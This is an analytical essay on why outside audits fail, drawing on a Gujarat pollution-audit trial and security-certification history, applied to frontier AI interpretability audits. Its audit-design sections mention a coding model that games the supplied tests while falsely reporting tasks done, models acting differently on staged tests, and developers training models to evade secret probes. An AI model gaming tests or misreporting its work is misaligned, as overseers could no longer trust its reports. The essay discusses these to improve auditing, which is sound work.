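Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors, who did not know that anyone would check, had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors were evidently making up numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

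The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Readings still bunched suspiciously below the limit, but much less than before. Some firms audited plants under both arrangements at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. This suggests the reforms worked at least partly by changing the incentives of existing auditors, rather than only by attracting more honest ones.

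Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. The reduction was statistically significant for water pollution but not for air. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

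Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need each other. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with re-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a reason to skip them. Two results hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, though other things could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the unreformed group after engineers had re-checked one of their clients there, so the prospect of a re-check may have some effect even when the plant chooses and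 pays the auditor.

The regulator acted on the results. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that new guidelines in 2015 required random assignment of auditors, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, and 3ie helped fund the study.

Two features of the trial would be hard to reproduce in an AI audit. First, engineers could return to the same chimney with the same instruments and find out whether the auditor had told the truth. If two teams examine a model's internals and disagree, both may be honest, so re-checks would have to include cases with a known answer, such as models with deliberately planted behaviours. Second, Gujarat's regulator had real power over the plants. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the utilities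 of about 10% of the plants in the sample at least once. An honest report could lead to disconnection, which made cleaning up worthwhile for a plant.

### The same incentives in frontier AI

Developers choose their outside examiners today, as vendors choose their laboratories. OpenAI selected the four organisations that it gave access to this November. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two sides usually negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. They also say that the developer has a lot of influence over the timing and scope of the work and over what the evaluator may publish. Someone relying on an AI evaluation may not know what the evaluator agreed not to look at, whereas buyers of certified firewalls can read the security target and look up the laboratory's licence.

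If a client drops it, an AI evaluator also has fewer alternatives than a security laboratory, which can look for another firewall vendor. An evaluator that loses access to a leading developer loses part of what it studies. Refusing fees, as Transluce does, therefore removes only part of the pressure to please developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize future access, but they cite no case in which an evaluator gave in.

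Developers may currently have less reason than firewall vendors to look for a lenient examiner, because in the United States they can generally release a model without any outside audit. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests that could block a release would change this. If months of revenue depended on a pass, developers would have a strong incentive to find a lenient tester. Mandatory audits would prevent developers from opting out, but they would make lab shopping worse unless somebody other than the developer picked the auditor.

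Confidential terms can damage trust even when nobody falsifies a result. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch later said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Nobody has shown that the score was wrong, but people who had thought FrontierMath was an independent test had to reconsider it.

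### What the remedies fix and what they leave

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They also cite it for the rule that payment should not depend on the result. A similar disclosure rule for benchmarks would have required Epoch to disclose its funding at the start. However, disclosure leaves the financial dependence in place. A hospital that learns an auditor gets half its income from the developer knows to be wary, but it cannot work out how much to discount the findings.

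Disclosure could be more effective if it covered abandoned audits. Suppose a public register recorded each audit when it began and kept the entry even if the developer ended the work early or moved to another auditor. The developer could then no longer try again with a new auditor in secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. It would also need to list audits that ended without a conclusion. Some of those would have innocent explanations, and a developer could still sound out several auditors before signing a contract.

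A revenue cap limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other professions often set the benchmark at 10% or 15% of annual fees. With equal fees, an auditor needs seven clients to keep each one below 15% and eleven to keep each one below 10%, which is difficult in frontier AI because there are not that many developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the threshold may have to be higher. An auditor could also take on clients outside frontier AI, as long as it does no consulting for the developers it audits. Even a strict cap would not reduce an auditor's dependence on developers for access to their models.

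Cooling-off periods require individuals who leave a developer to wait before auditing it, and those who leave an auditor to wait before joining a company they audited. This reduces the temptation to go easy on a former colleague or a future employer, but it also shrinks the pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations in the field employ only a few hundred people. They suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions when a long wait is impractical. They would also bar lead auditors from owning direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Many experts hold shares in developers that are still private, and those shares are hard to sell at short notice.

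The Gujarat case gives some reason to doubt that such rules are enough. Gujarat limited how many consecutive years an auditor could work for a plant and how many plants each team could audit, and it threatened auditors with decertification, yet auditors still invented their readings. Each rule restricted the relationship between the plant and its auditor, but the plant still chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the numbers.

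Having someone else pay for the audit changes more. Insurers are an obvious candidate because they lose money when an evaluation misses something. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes how insurance laboratories test burglar alarms. The evaluator starts with a clear idea of what an alarm should do, looks for flaws within a fixed budget, perhaps two weeks of one person's time, and then approves the device, rejects it or demands changes. The vendor doesn't decide what gets tested. An insurer would take similar care in checking a model for flaws that could lead to losses its policies cover. It has much less reason to care about harms that the policy excludes, or about a disaster so large that it could not pay the claims, and some of the most serious worries about frontier models are of that kind.

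Buyers could also pay for audits. NASA and the American nuclear weapons programme have gone further by hiring a competitor of the company that built the system and tying its payment to the number of bugs it found. That gives the examiner a strong incentive to look hard, but it may also reward long lists of trivial faults, and any developer would be reluctant to show its weights to a rival. Most buyers of AI are in a weaker position than NASA. A single hospital can't afford a frontier audit, and each hospital would rather wait for another one to pay. A levy avoids this because everyone in the industry pays into a pool. Brundage and colleagues list both levies and pools run by a regulator among the options. They do not yet recommend a payment model but call for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

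Assignment by a third party stops lab shopping, but a pool doesn't if the developer still chooses who receives the money. In the example with five laboratories, 3.8% of certified products are faulty under random assignment, instead of 9.5%. Random assignment doesn't make the lenient laboratory stricter, which is why Gujarat needed re-checks as well. It can also send a job to someone who doesn't understand it, as the French did deliberately with the tachograph, so the draw should include only auditors with the right expertise. For interpretability work on a frontier model, that might leave three or four organisations, and fewer after excluding those with financial ties to the developer. For example, Goodfire could not sensibly audit Anthropic, which is one of its investors.

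Whoever assigns the auditors gains influence over them. *System Evaluation and Assurance* gives an example from the British health service, which tested a Danish encryption product and a far more expensive British one that let the authorities recover the keys, as the signals intelligence agency GCHQ wanted. Anderson writes that the Danish product worked and the British one did not, but that a laboratory licensed by GCHQ then reported the opposite. If that account is right, the laboratory was protecting its relationship with a government agency rather than with a paying vendor. A body that assigns AI auditors should therefore have no stake in whether a particular model passes, which may be difficult for a government that wants its country's developers to win. Assigning auditors by a published random draw would limit the body's discretion.

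Random assignment also works only if the audited company has to let the assigned auditor in, as the plants in Gujarat had to. A developer that can refuse an auditor, reject members of its team or restrict what they see can defeat random assignment without choosing an auditor itself. Under a system of assigned auditors, OpenAI would have to give up its present power to approve an evaluator's staff, except on narrow grounds such as security clearance, and let someone else settle disputes about access.

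## Narrow scope and the protection profile

An independent auditor can still write a misleading report if the audit covers the wrong things. Security evaluation has had three versions of this problem. Evaluators have tested products against the wrong threat. Vendors have limited the evaluation to the parts that were easy to evaluate. The people who write protection profiles and security targets have assumed that the "environment" in which customers run the product would take care of the hard part. In all three cases, the laboratory may do its work well, and the certificate may be accurate about what was evaluated.

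### Locks that resisted picking

Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open by bumping, in which an intruder taps a specially cut key so that the pins jump and the lock turns. The American standards for these locks required them to resist picking for a set time and did not mention bumping. Anderson and Fuloria say that vendors had in effect written the standards and chosen threats they could deal with fairly easily.

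Some smartcard evaluations had the same fault. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, an industry profile for smartcards dealt largely with keeping the chip's design secret, through nondisclosure agreements and shredding waste. Most real attackers didn't need the design, because they probed the chip or measured its power consumption. A German profile for the cards that doctors and nurses use to log on to hospital computers covered such attacks in detail. Both profiles required the same assurance level, EAL4+, so a buyer who looked only at the level would have missed the difference.

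### The boundary around the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was a tamper-resistant processor for storing cryptographic keys, and the first device to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140. Anyone trying to extract the keys physically had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that banks ran on the device to manage their keys. Researchers at Cambridge found that they could recover the keys without attacking the hardware, by sending the software a series of commands that it accepted.

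The hardware rating was correct, but Anderson and Fuloria write that most of IBM's customers did not know it covered only the hardware, and that IBM did little to tell them. Murdoch and colleagues connect the case to Ware's 1970 report, which warned that tests might not be able to show that the boundary between certified and uncertified parts would hold. In 2012 they still knew of no general method for reasoning about systems built from parts that deserve different amounts of trust.

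A vendor can also draw the boundary too widely. Patel describes evaluations that stall because the vendor has included a third-party library and can't produce the design evidence for it. So a vendor that draws a narrow boundary is sometimes being honest about what it can prove. But certifiers sometimes object that a boundary is too narrow. The revision history of one Canadian security target records that the vendor expanded the boundary in response to the certifier's comments.

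### Windows in a friendly environment

In July 1995 the National Security Agency's evaluation centre gave Windows NT a C2 rating, which was supposed to mean that the system could keep unauthorised people out of particular files and record their attempts. At a conference in Washington that spring, a consultant had read, copied and deleted files on a Windows NT machine by starting it from a floppy disk, so that Windows and its access controls never ran. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports the agency's position that no system could earn a C2 rating unless the operating system and its hardware prevented this. The head of Microsoft's certification team explained the apparent contradiction by saying that the two Compaq computers in the evaluation had disabled floppy drives. He said the agency tended to treat the floppy problem as a matter of physical security, which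 left it to the customer's administrators.

The Defense Department had bought close to 100,000 copies of Windows NT over three years. One of its agencies was about to install the system across a 6,500-node network, although a review the agency had commissioned concluded that the system could not provide C2 security because of the floppy problem. The agency's chief information officer had not heard of that conclusion and said, "We look to NSA for authority on these matters."

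Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 in October 2002. The protection profile used was NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the agency had derived from the C2 class of 1985. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and was not meant for places that faced determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumed that every other computer on the network was under the same management. It listed no explicit threats because its requirements came from a statement of policy.

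In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro translated these assumptions for buyers as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and warned them against installing software from any developer they didn't trust completely. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better. When a reader pointed out that the profile described the risk as "moderate", Shapiro replied in *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002) that the word was very unfortunate. He blamed a kind of grade inflation among people who feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

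Shapiro is right about the profile but goes too far in writing that EAL4 does not require anyone to examine the software at all. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the evaluators installed five configurations, including a domain controller and networked workstations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each, and added tests of their own. They also allowed for users who might try to get round the controls. The common criticism that Windows earned its certificates only in stripped-down configurations fits the 1995 rating, as the floppy drives show, but doesn't fit Windows 2000 well. The weak point of the Windows 2000 evaluation was the assumption that the whole network was under a single management, which ruled out the internet. The profile asked only for EAL3, so Microsoft's extra level meant a closer examination against the same modest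 requirements. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) complains that people overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security, which seems a fair criticism of both the certificate's admirers and its critics.

Every product needs some assumptions about its surroundings. Patel argues that each assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them together leave little to evaluate. The European profiles for smartcards that create legally binding signatures went wrong in this way. The citizen reads a document on a PC and the card signs it, but the profiles excluded the PC because securing it was too hard. A virus could therefore show the citizen one document and have the card sign another.

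Ware had proposed a remedy in 1970. Inspectors would certify the design and also each installation, checking that the safeguards were present and working where people used the system. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria certify only the design.

### Exact conformance

Vendors often used their freedom to define the scope. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier analysed 1,876 security targets of products with valid certificates. On average, only 14% of products conformed to any protection profile, though the share differed widely between categories. The number of security requirements varied enormously among databases and operating systems that didn't conform to a protection profile. A buyer might have compared a certified database evaluated for access control with another evaluated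 for data protection.

The American scheme took most of this freedom away. Arnold and Compton (2013), in *Exact Conformance*, told a Common Criteria conference that the scheme no longer accepted "a-la-cart" security targets. Vendors could not skip a profile's requirements or add their own claims. Where a profile offered options, such as a choice of encryption methods, vendors could select only from those. The international standard later adopted the idea, first in a trial addendum in 2017 and then in a final version, CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021).

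Exact conformance made certificates comparable. Evaluators measure two firewalls against the same requirements with the same prescribed tests, and neither vendor can leave out a difficult one. But it also removed the choice of how deeply a product is examined. Under the older system, a vendor whose customers faced serious threats could pay for a higher assurance level. Now every product in the category gets the same examination. A vendor can still hire someone to attack its product for longer, but the certificate won't reflect it.

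atsec (2012), a commercial evaluation laboratory, reported that many software vendors found the change troubling and that customers were still asking for higher levels. In another atsec post, *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a staff member argued that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". atsec has an interest in this view because it sells expert judgement, and the claim is too strong, since a checklist does catch a firewall that accepts a broken chain of certificates. But Patel, who worked under the new system, writes that the tests try one requirement at a time, so they can all miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact.

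Exact conformance also lets whoever writes the profile, rather than the vendor, set too narrow a scope. If the profile omits bumping, every lock in the category can be certified without a bumping test. In February 2025 NIAP added a partial safeguard, described in atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*. A profile must now cover a product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". Under such a rule, a vendor that marketed a device to banks for managing keys would find it hard to get a certificate for the casing alone.

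### What an interpretability audit has to specify

All three mistakes are easy to make with an AI model. An auditor can search for lies in conversation when the real danger is an agent that cheats on long tasks. A developer can offer the bare model for examination when customers use it with a web browser, a memory and access to their files. And both can assume that a separate monitoring system will catch whatever the model does wrong, without anyone testing the monitor. Because the auditor has no security target to work from, the report itself has to fix the following:

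- The model snapshot, identified by a digital fingerprint of the weights. A single product name can cover several checkpoints, customised versions and internal variants.
- The surrounding system, including the standing instructions, tools, memory and filters, and any software that passes requests to other models.
- The layers and tools. A probe that reads layer 20 may miss a signal that appears only in layer 50, and an auditor who names 300 features out of many thousands has not looked at the rest.
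- The behaviours the auditor searched for, defined closely enough that two people reading the same transcript would usually agree on whether it shows one.
- The input distribution, meaning where the prompts came from and how the auditor sampled them. A model may behave differently on staged tests, in other languages or after several hours of work.
- The exclusions, with the reason for each and whether the auditor or the developer asked for it.

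### Rewriting "no deceptive features were found"

Suppose a report on a coding model contains the sentence "No deceptive features were found." Nobody could prove this wrong. "Deceptive" might mean lying to users, hiding mistakes or behaving well only during tests. "Features" depends on which autoencoder the auditor trained and how people labeled what it learned. "Found" could describe an afternoon's search or three months of work. If a customer later catches the model in a lie, the auditor can reply that no feature corresponded to the lie.

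With invented figures, a version that someone could check might read:

> The auditors examined snapshot 7 with the standing instructions, file access and terminal that customers receive. They searched for one behaviour, in which the model writes code that passes the supplied tests without doing the task and tells the user that the task is done. They ran 20,000 tasks drawn at random from one month of English-language customer requests. A probe reading layer 40 flagged 240 runs. Two engineers read all 240 and found no case of the behaviour. The same procedure caught 300 of 400 known cases from models trained to behave this way. The audit did not cover other kinds of deception, versions that customers had customised, or the developer's internal models. It also left out tasks longer than two hours, at the developer's request.

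Another team with the same access could repeat every step and might get a different answer. Readers can also use the figures to estimate an upper limit on the cheating rate. If the model cheats in a share r of such tasks and the procedure catches 75% of cases, the chance of catching none in 20,000 runs is about e^(−15,000r), which falls to 5% when r is 1 in 5,000. The audit is therefore good evidence that the model cheats less often than that on tasks of this kind, as long as its natural cheating is as easy to catch as the planted kind, which is a large assumption. If customers set the model a million tasks a day, a rate just below 1 in 5,000 would still mean almost 200 cheats daily.

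The longer statement sounds less reassuring than the original, so a developer may well prefer the original. The longer statement's usefulness also depends on which behaviour it covers, because an auditor could write an equally careful statement about a behaviour that no customer is worried about.

### One component or the whole company

Brundage and colleagues think that even careful audits of single components mislead people. They want auditors to treat the whole company as the main unit, and to study its computing hardware and governance as well as its models. They describe several ways a true finding about one part gives a false picture of the rest. An auditor might examine the flagship product while an internal tool runs with much broader permissions. Customers might get a different setup from the one tested, because somebody has relaxed a filter or switched on a new tool. A model that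 refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when an agent system splits the work into steps. Or a company may protect its public interface well but store its weights badly, so a thief who takes them can run the model without any of the safeguards.

A narrow audit scope is the IBM 4758 problem on a larger scale. The Hugging Face break-in supports the case for auditing more than released products, since an audit limited to them would have missed it.

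Broad claims are hard to test. An evaluator can compare the cipher suites a vendor claims with those the firewall accepts, but it is much less clear what observation would refute "this company manages its risks well". Auditors asked such a broad question are likely to rely on reading policies and interviewing staff, because those are available for the whole company and measurements are not. Patel's stalled evaluations suggest that a wide boundary also risks including parts for which nobody can produce evidence.

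The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may concentrate on one component if the auditor presents its conclusions in the context of the whole company. Some company-wide claims can also be tested, such as "This list includes every model that the company runs with access to its own code." An auditor could compare the list with records of computing use and ask what any unexplained hours were for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that gaps in a company's account of its computing could show that it doesn't fully understand its own activities, or that it is trying to mislead the auditor.

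A workable arrangement would start with such an inventory. Auditors would then examine the riskiest entries, each under its own scope statement. They would also publish a list of the entries nobody had examined, using general descriptions where the details are secret. A hospital could then see that the auditors had tested the standard model but not the customised version its supplier sells. At least one audit should cover a complete system as customers run it, because parts that work well separately can cause problems together. This would not produce a single verdict on the company, and I doubt that anyone could test such a verdict.

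### Behaviour that nobody can list

Exact conformance works for firewalls because the claims in a profile are lists of cipher suites, protocol versions and key sizes, which an evaluator can check item by item. Patel argues that it does not work for a machine-learning component, because the component's behaviour is a learned function, its version changes whenever the weights do, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. He finds it unclear what a security requirement for even a classifier should assert, or how a prescribed test would check it, and these problems are harder for a general-purpose language model.

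A profile for interpretability audits could list searches the auditor must run, rather than behaviours the model is guaranteed not to have. It might name ten behaviours and require the auditor to look for each one on tasks drawn from real use, with a method that catches at least 80% of planted cases and wrongly flags no more than 2% of sound ones. Two developers' results would then be comparable, without anyone claiming that the ten behaviours were the only dangerous ones. The profile could also reserve a fixed number of days for the auditor to pursue anything suspicious, which would recover some of the depth lost to exact conformance. The report would have to keep those findings separate, because they would depend on the auditor's skill and luck.

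Such a profile could not be as open as one for firewalls. Patel advises vendors to run the laboratory's published tests on their own products first. This is harmless for firewalls, but a developer that knew the exact prompts and probes could train a model to get past them. The profile's writers could publish the behaviours and the required detection rates but keep the test prompts and planted-behaviour models secret.

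### Who should write the profiles

Under the Common Criteria, anyone can propose a protection profile and have a laboratory of their choice evaluate it. The evaluators check that the profile is complete, consistent and technically sound. But *System Evaluation and Assurance* points out that nobody has to produce evidence that the profile corresponds to the real world, and Anderson has seen a few that ignored published work on relevant vulnerabilities. This freedom let the French write a relaxed profile for their tachograph.

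A government can also write a narrow profile, as the NSA did with the one that excluded internet use from the Windows 2000 evaluation. American profiles now involve a wider mix of contributors. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) invites government agencies and industry to join the technical communities that develop and maintain profiles. For application software, AppSW-iTC's *cPP APP SW* (2022) credits representatives of industry, government, testing laboratories and universities. A mixed committee makes it harder for one group to choose all the threats. But Jarvis notes that profiles take a lot of time and effort, and large vendors can most easily spare people for that.

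AI developers know more than anyone about how their models fail, so a committee without them would probably write a poor profile. But like the lock makers, they have a reason to prefer threats they can already handle. Interpretability companies have an interest too, because a profile that required a particular kind of tool would bring business to the companies that sell it. Those who would bear the losses, such as hospitals, insurers and public agencies, could decide which behaviours and conditions of use the profile must cover. Developers and toolmakers would advise on how to test for them, but would not vote on what to leave out.

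It would help to require a profile's writers to compare each draft with the record of incidents and published attacks, and to explain every omission in public, naming whoever asked for it. Under a rule like NIAP's on core functionality, auditors would have to examine a model with its tools switched on if it is sold as an autonomous agent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating those a company has chosen. This would give auditors some protection against a bad profile.

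Profiles also need a way to change when attackers learn something new. Underwriters' Laboratories set up a task force to rewrite its lock standards after bumping became widely known. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, insurers' laboratories in countries such as Germany have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American ones have been reluctant to do so, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. For AI audits, any researcher who demonstrates a dangerous behaviour that the profile omits should be able to trigger a review with a deadline, and developers should not be able to block it.

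## Paperwork compliance and how certified products have fared

A profile can list the right threats without specifying what counts as proof that a product resists them. Product assurance is evidence that the product itself resists failure, such as the result of holding a flame to a fire door for an hour. Checking that the door factory's staff follow a quality manual gives only process assurance, which is evidence that the vendor followed a sound method. Paperwork compliance begins when buyers need product assurance but get only process assurance, usually as documents.

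Process assurance checks how a product was made, which helps when the property that matters can't be measured directly. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) compares safety and security standards with the standard for XML, a document format. Anyone can tell whether a document follows the XML rules by examining it. Software's contribution to an aircraft's safety can't be measured directly, so the aviation standard covers how engineers write and test the software as well as the software itself. Security is hard to measure too, because testers can try only some attacks and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

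### How documents replace tests

Certification schemes shift from evaluating the product to evaluating the vendor's process in small steps that are each easy to defend. Evaluators can't try every attack, so they ask how the vendor works. They can't watch the engineers themselves, so they ask for documents describing the work. To make judgments of those documents consistent, the standard lists what each one must contain. A vendor can then meet the standard by producing documents with the required contents, whether or not this improves the product.

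Under the Common Criteria, a vendor seeking certification at EAL3 or above has to describe the security measures that protect the product's design at the vendor's own premises, and the evaluators have to confirm that staff apply them. The vendor has to justify that the measures are adequate only at EAL6 and EAL7. At EAL3 to EAL5, a vendor with weak measures could therefore in principle pass by describing them fully and applying them consistently.

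Graydon and Kelly looked for gaps of this kind by rewriting the standard as an argument. Its main claim was the one buyers want to rely on, that the product's defences work and are sufficient. The standard's requirements served as supporting claims, each resting on the evidence the standard demanded for it. Graydon then criticised the argument step by step and raised 173 objections. He dropped 52 after checking them against the standard. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence. For example, the standard did not demand complete evidence that the vendor had built the delivered product from the source code given to the evaluators. It required vendors to explain their choice of assurance requirements, but the accompanying methodology accepted any explanation without obvious inconsistencies.

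These were the judgements of one researcher, who claimed no particular expertise in software security, and the standard has changed since. Graydon and Kelly also accept that a general standard has to cover test procedures rather than test results, because its writers can't know what the product will be. The results have to come from each evaluation, so much depends on what evaluators do.

### Nine ways for an evaluation to go wrong

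Patel, the former evaluator whose account of a firewall evaluation appears above, sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes that follow the order of an evaluation's steps.

| Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary takes in parts that nobody can document, or leaves out parts that customers rely on |
| Choice of profile | The product lacks something the profile requires, such as local storage for audit records |
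| Claims | The product does not behave as the security target claims |
| Evidence | Documents lack the detail evaluators need, or test records do not reveal why a test passed |
| Cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about a library or chip that it did not build |
| Test coverage | Testing is thinnest where the product is hardest to test |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers imagine a determined attack, while evaluators make a limited search |
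| Guidance | The vendor's instructions do not lead to the evaluated configuration |
| After certification | Updates and changed settings move the product away from the version that evaluators examined |

Problems in the evidence class usually come from documents written for another purpose. Evaluators need a functional specification that describes each security interface precisely enough to check. Vendors sometimes assemble one from datasheets, which explain what the product is for but not what its interfaces do, or supply a version number that nobody can match to the firmware being tested. The laboratory and vendor then send the document back and forth until it can support the required checks. Patel says this mostly causes delay and rarely makes a product fail. However, these revisions can improve the document without changing the product.

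Test records can also be too weak to support a verdict. If an evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows scrambled traffic and then a disconnection. This proves that the device refused the login, but not why. To confirm that the wrong password was the reason, a reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

The test coverage problem comes from the product's design, and the certificate doesn't mention the difficulties or the workarounds. A device that uses encrypted connections may have to act both as a server, which answers connections, and as a client, which starts them. Testing the server is routine because the evaluator's own computer starts each connection and has all the tools. To test the client, the evaluator has to make the device start the connection, and some devices offer no convenient way to do this. Patel sometimes had to copy the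 test tools onto the device. Other requirements cover how a device handles failures, such as refusing to start if a self-test fails. Evaluators often can't cause the failure from outside, so the vendor supplies a modified build, and the laboratory tests something slightly different from what customers buy.

Buyers are most likely to overestimate the work done in vulnerability analysis. In the American type of evaluation, evaluators search public sources for known flaws that might apply to the product, then try to exploit them. They assume an attacker with "basic attack potential", meaning limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. They search by name, so if the vendor has not disclosed that the device contains an outdated encryption library, nobody will look up that library's flaws. Even a deeper analysis covers only the attacks that evaluators think to try. Researchers defeated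 one certified device for entering card PINs by making a hole in its casing and pushing a paperclip through to tap an internal connection.

Patel still thinks the search is worthwhile, because it reliably catches known flaws and easy ones when the list of components is honest. He says this class is the furthest from his own hands-on work. His experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and confidentiality rules prevent him from describing his clients' products. He makes no claim about how often each failure occurs, so his taxonomy explains how a weak product could get a certificate but not how many do.

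### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, is the largest attempt to measure outcomes for certified products. The researchers collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared each product's name, maker and version with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws.

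Of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, 59% became public after the certification date. This is only limited evidence that the evaluations were poor. A product may stay in use for many years after its evaluation, so researchers have more time to find flaws afterwards than before, and evaluators can't look up flaws that haven't been published.

The remaining 41% were already public when the product received its certificate, which looks worse. Vendors had probably patched some of them by then, but the certification documents don't list which patches a product includes. In one case, though, the vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were public before the product was certified and that a search of public sources should have found.

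Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with higher evaluation assurance levels (EALs) had fewer or less severe known vulnerabilities. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is negative when products that rank higher on one measure tend to rank lower on the other. The correlation between EAL and the number of known vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is close to zero and not statistically significant. The correlation between EAL and the average severity of those vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less severe flaws. The researchers call this a strong relationship, which seems generous, because EAL is associated with only about 8% of the variation in severity rankings (the square of −0.28).

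Even that result covers only a small part of the market. The software found a matching product record for 684 certificates, or 13%, and at least one vulnerability for 362. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89% were correct. The counts also include flaws outside the evaluated scope, in parts of a product that the laboratory had no duty to examine.

The number of known flaws also depends on how many people look for them. A popular operating system gets far more attention than an obscure encryption device, whatever their evaluation levels. Makers who pay for a high level may be more careful in other ways, so the correlation between level and severity doesn't show that the evaluation caused it. The study didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, but it found that the common types of weakness, such as buffer overflows, resembled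 those in open-source software.

The analysis also left out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database. The software found only two distinct vulnerabilities among all the certified cards. Some of the most thorough Common Criteria evaluations are of smartcards and similar chips, so we can learn little from the correlations about how well certification works at its best. The main evidence on that question is a few well-known failures.

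### ROCA and EUCLEAK

The security flaw now known as ROCA was present from at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at EAL5+ under the Common Criteria. It affected RSA keys, which smartcards can use to sign documents. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can split the product back into those primes can forge signatures. A software library from the German chipmaker Infineon chose primes with a special structure that made this feasible for an attacker who had only the public key. CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the announcement by the Masaryk University researchers who helped discover the flaw, puts the cost of breaking a 2048-bit key at $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time, and a 1024-bit key at $40 to $80. By October 2017 the researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys.

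They had found it by generating large numbers of keys on smartcards, exporting them and studying their statistical properties, without taking a chip apart or reading the library's code. The random number generator worked properly, so testing the generator alone would not have revealed the flaw. Evaluators could have found it by collecting enough finished keys and looking for patterns, but apparently nobody did so or recognised what the patterns meant.

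In a similar case four years earlier, Bernstein and co-authors had broken 184 keys from government-issued smartcards in Taiwan. The manufacturer and the certification authority both advertised the cards as passing stringent certification, but the random number generators behind the broken keys fell far short of the standards. In slides on ROCA, Ansper (2017) argued that such a flaw could pass certification because certificates do not establish security against known and unknown threats.

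EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, lasted longer. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found that one step in producing a digital signature took slightly different amounts of time depending on a secret number. Roche could work out the number and copy a YubiKey, a widely used login token, by recording the chip's electromagnetic signals with a nearby probe for a few minutes. The vulnerable library had been in use for 14 years, and the chips that ran it had gone through about 80 evaluations at the top two of the Common Criteria's five levels of vulnerability analysis.

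If each of those evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. This suggests that either the chance of finding it was below 5% or the evaluations were not independent. They probably weren't, because many were of new versions of chips that evaluators had already examined. One pair of related chips received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. A laboratory has little reason to re-examine unchanged code from scratch when the product has already passed.

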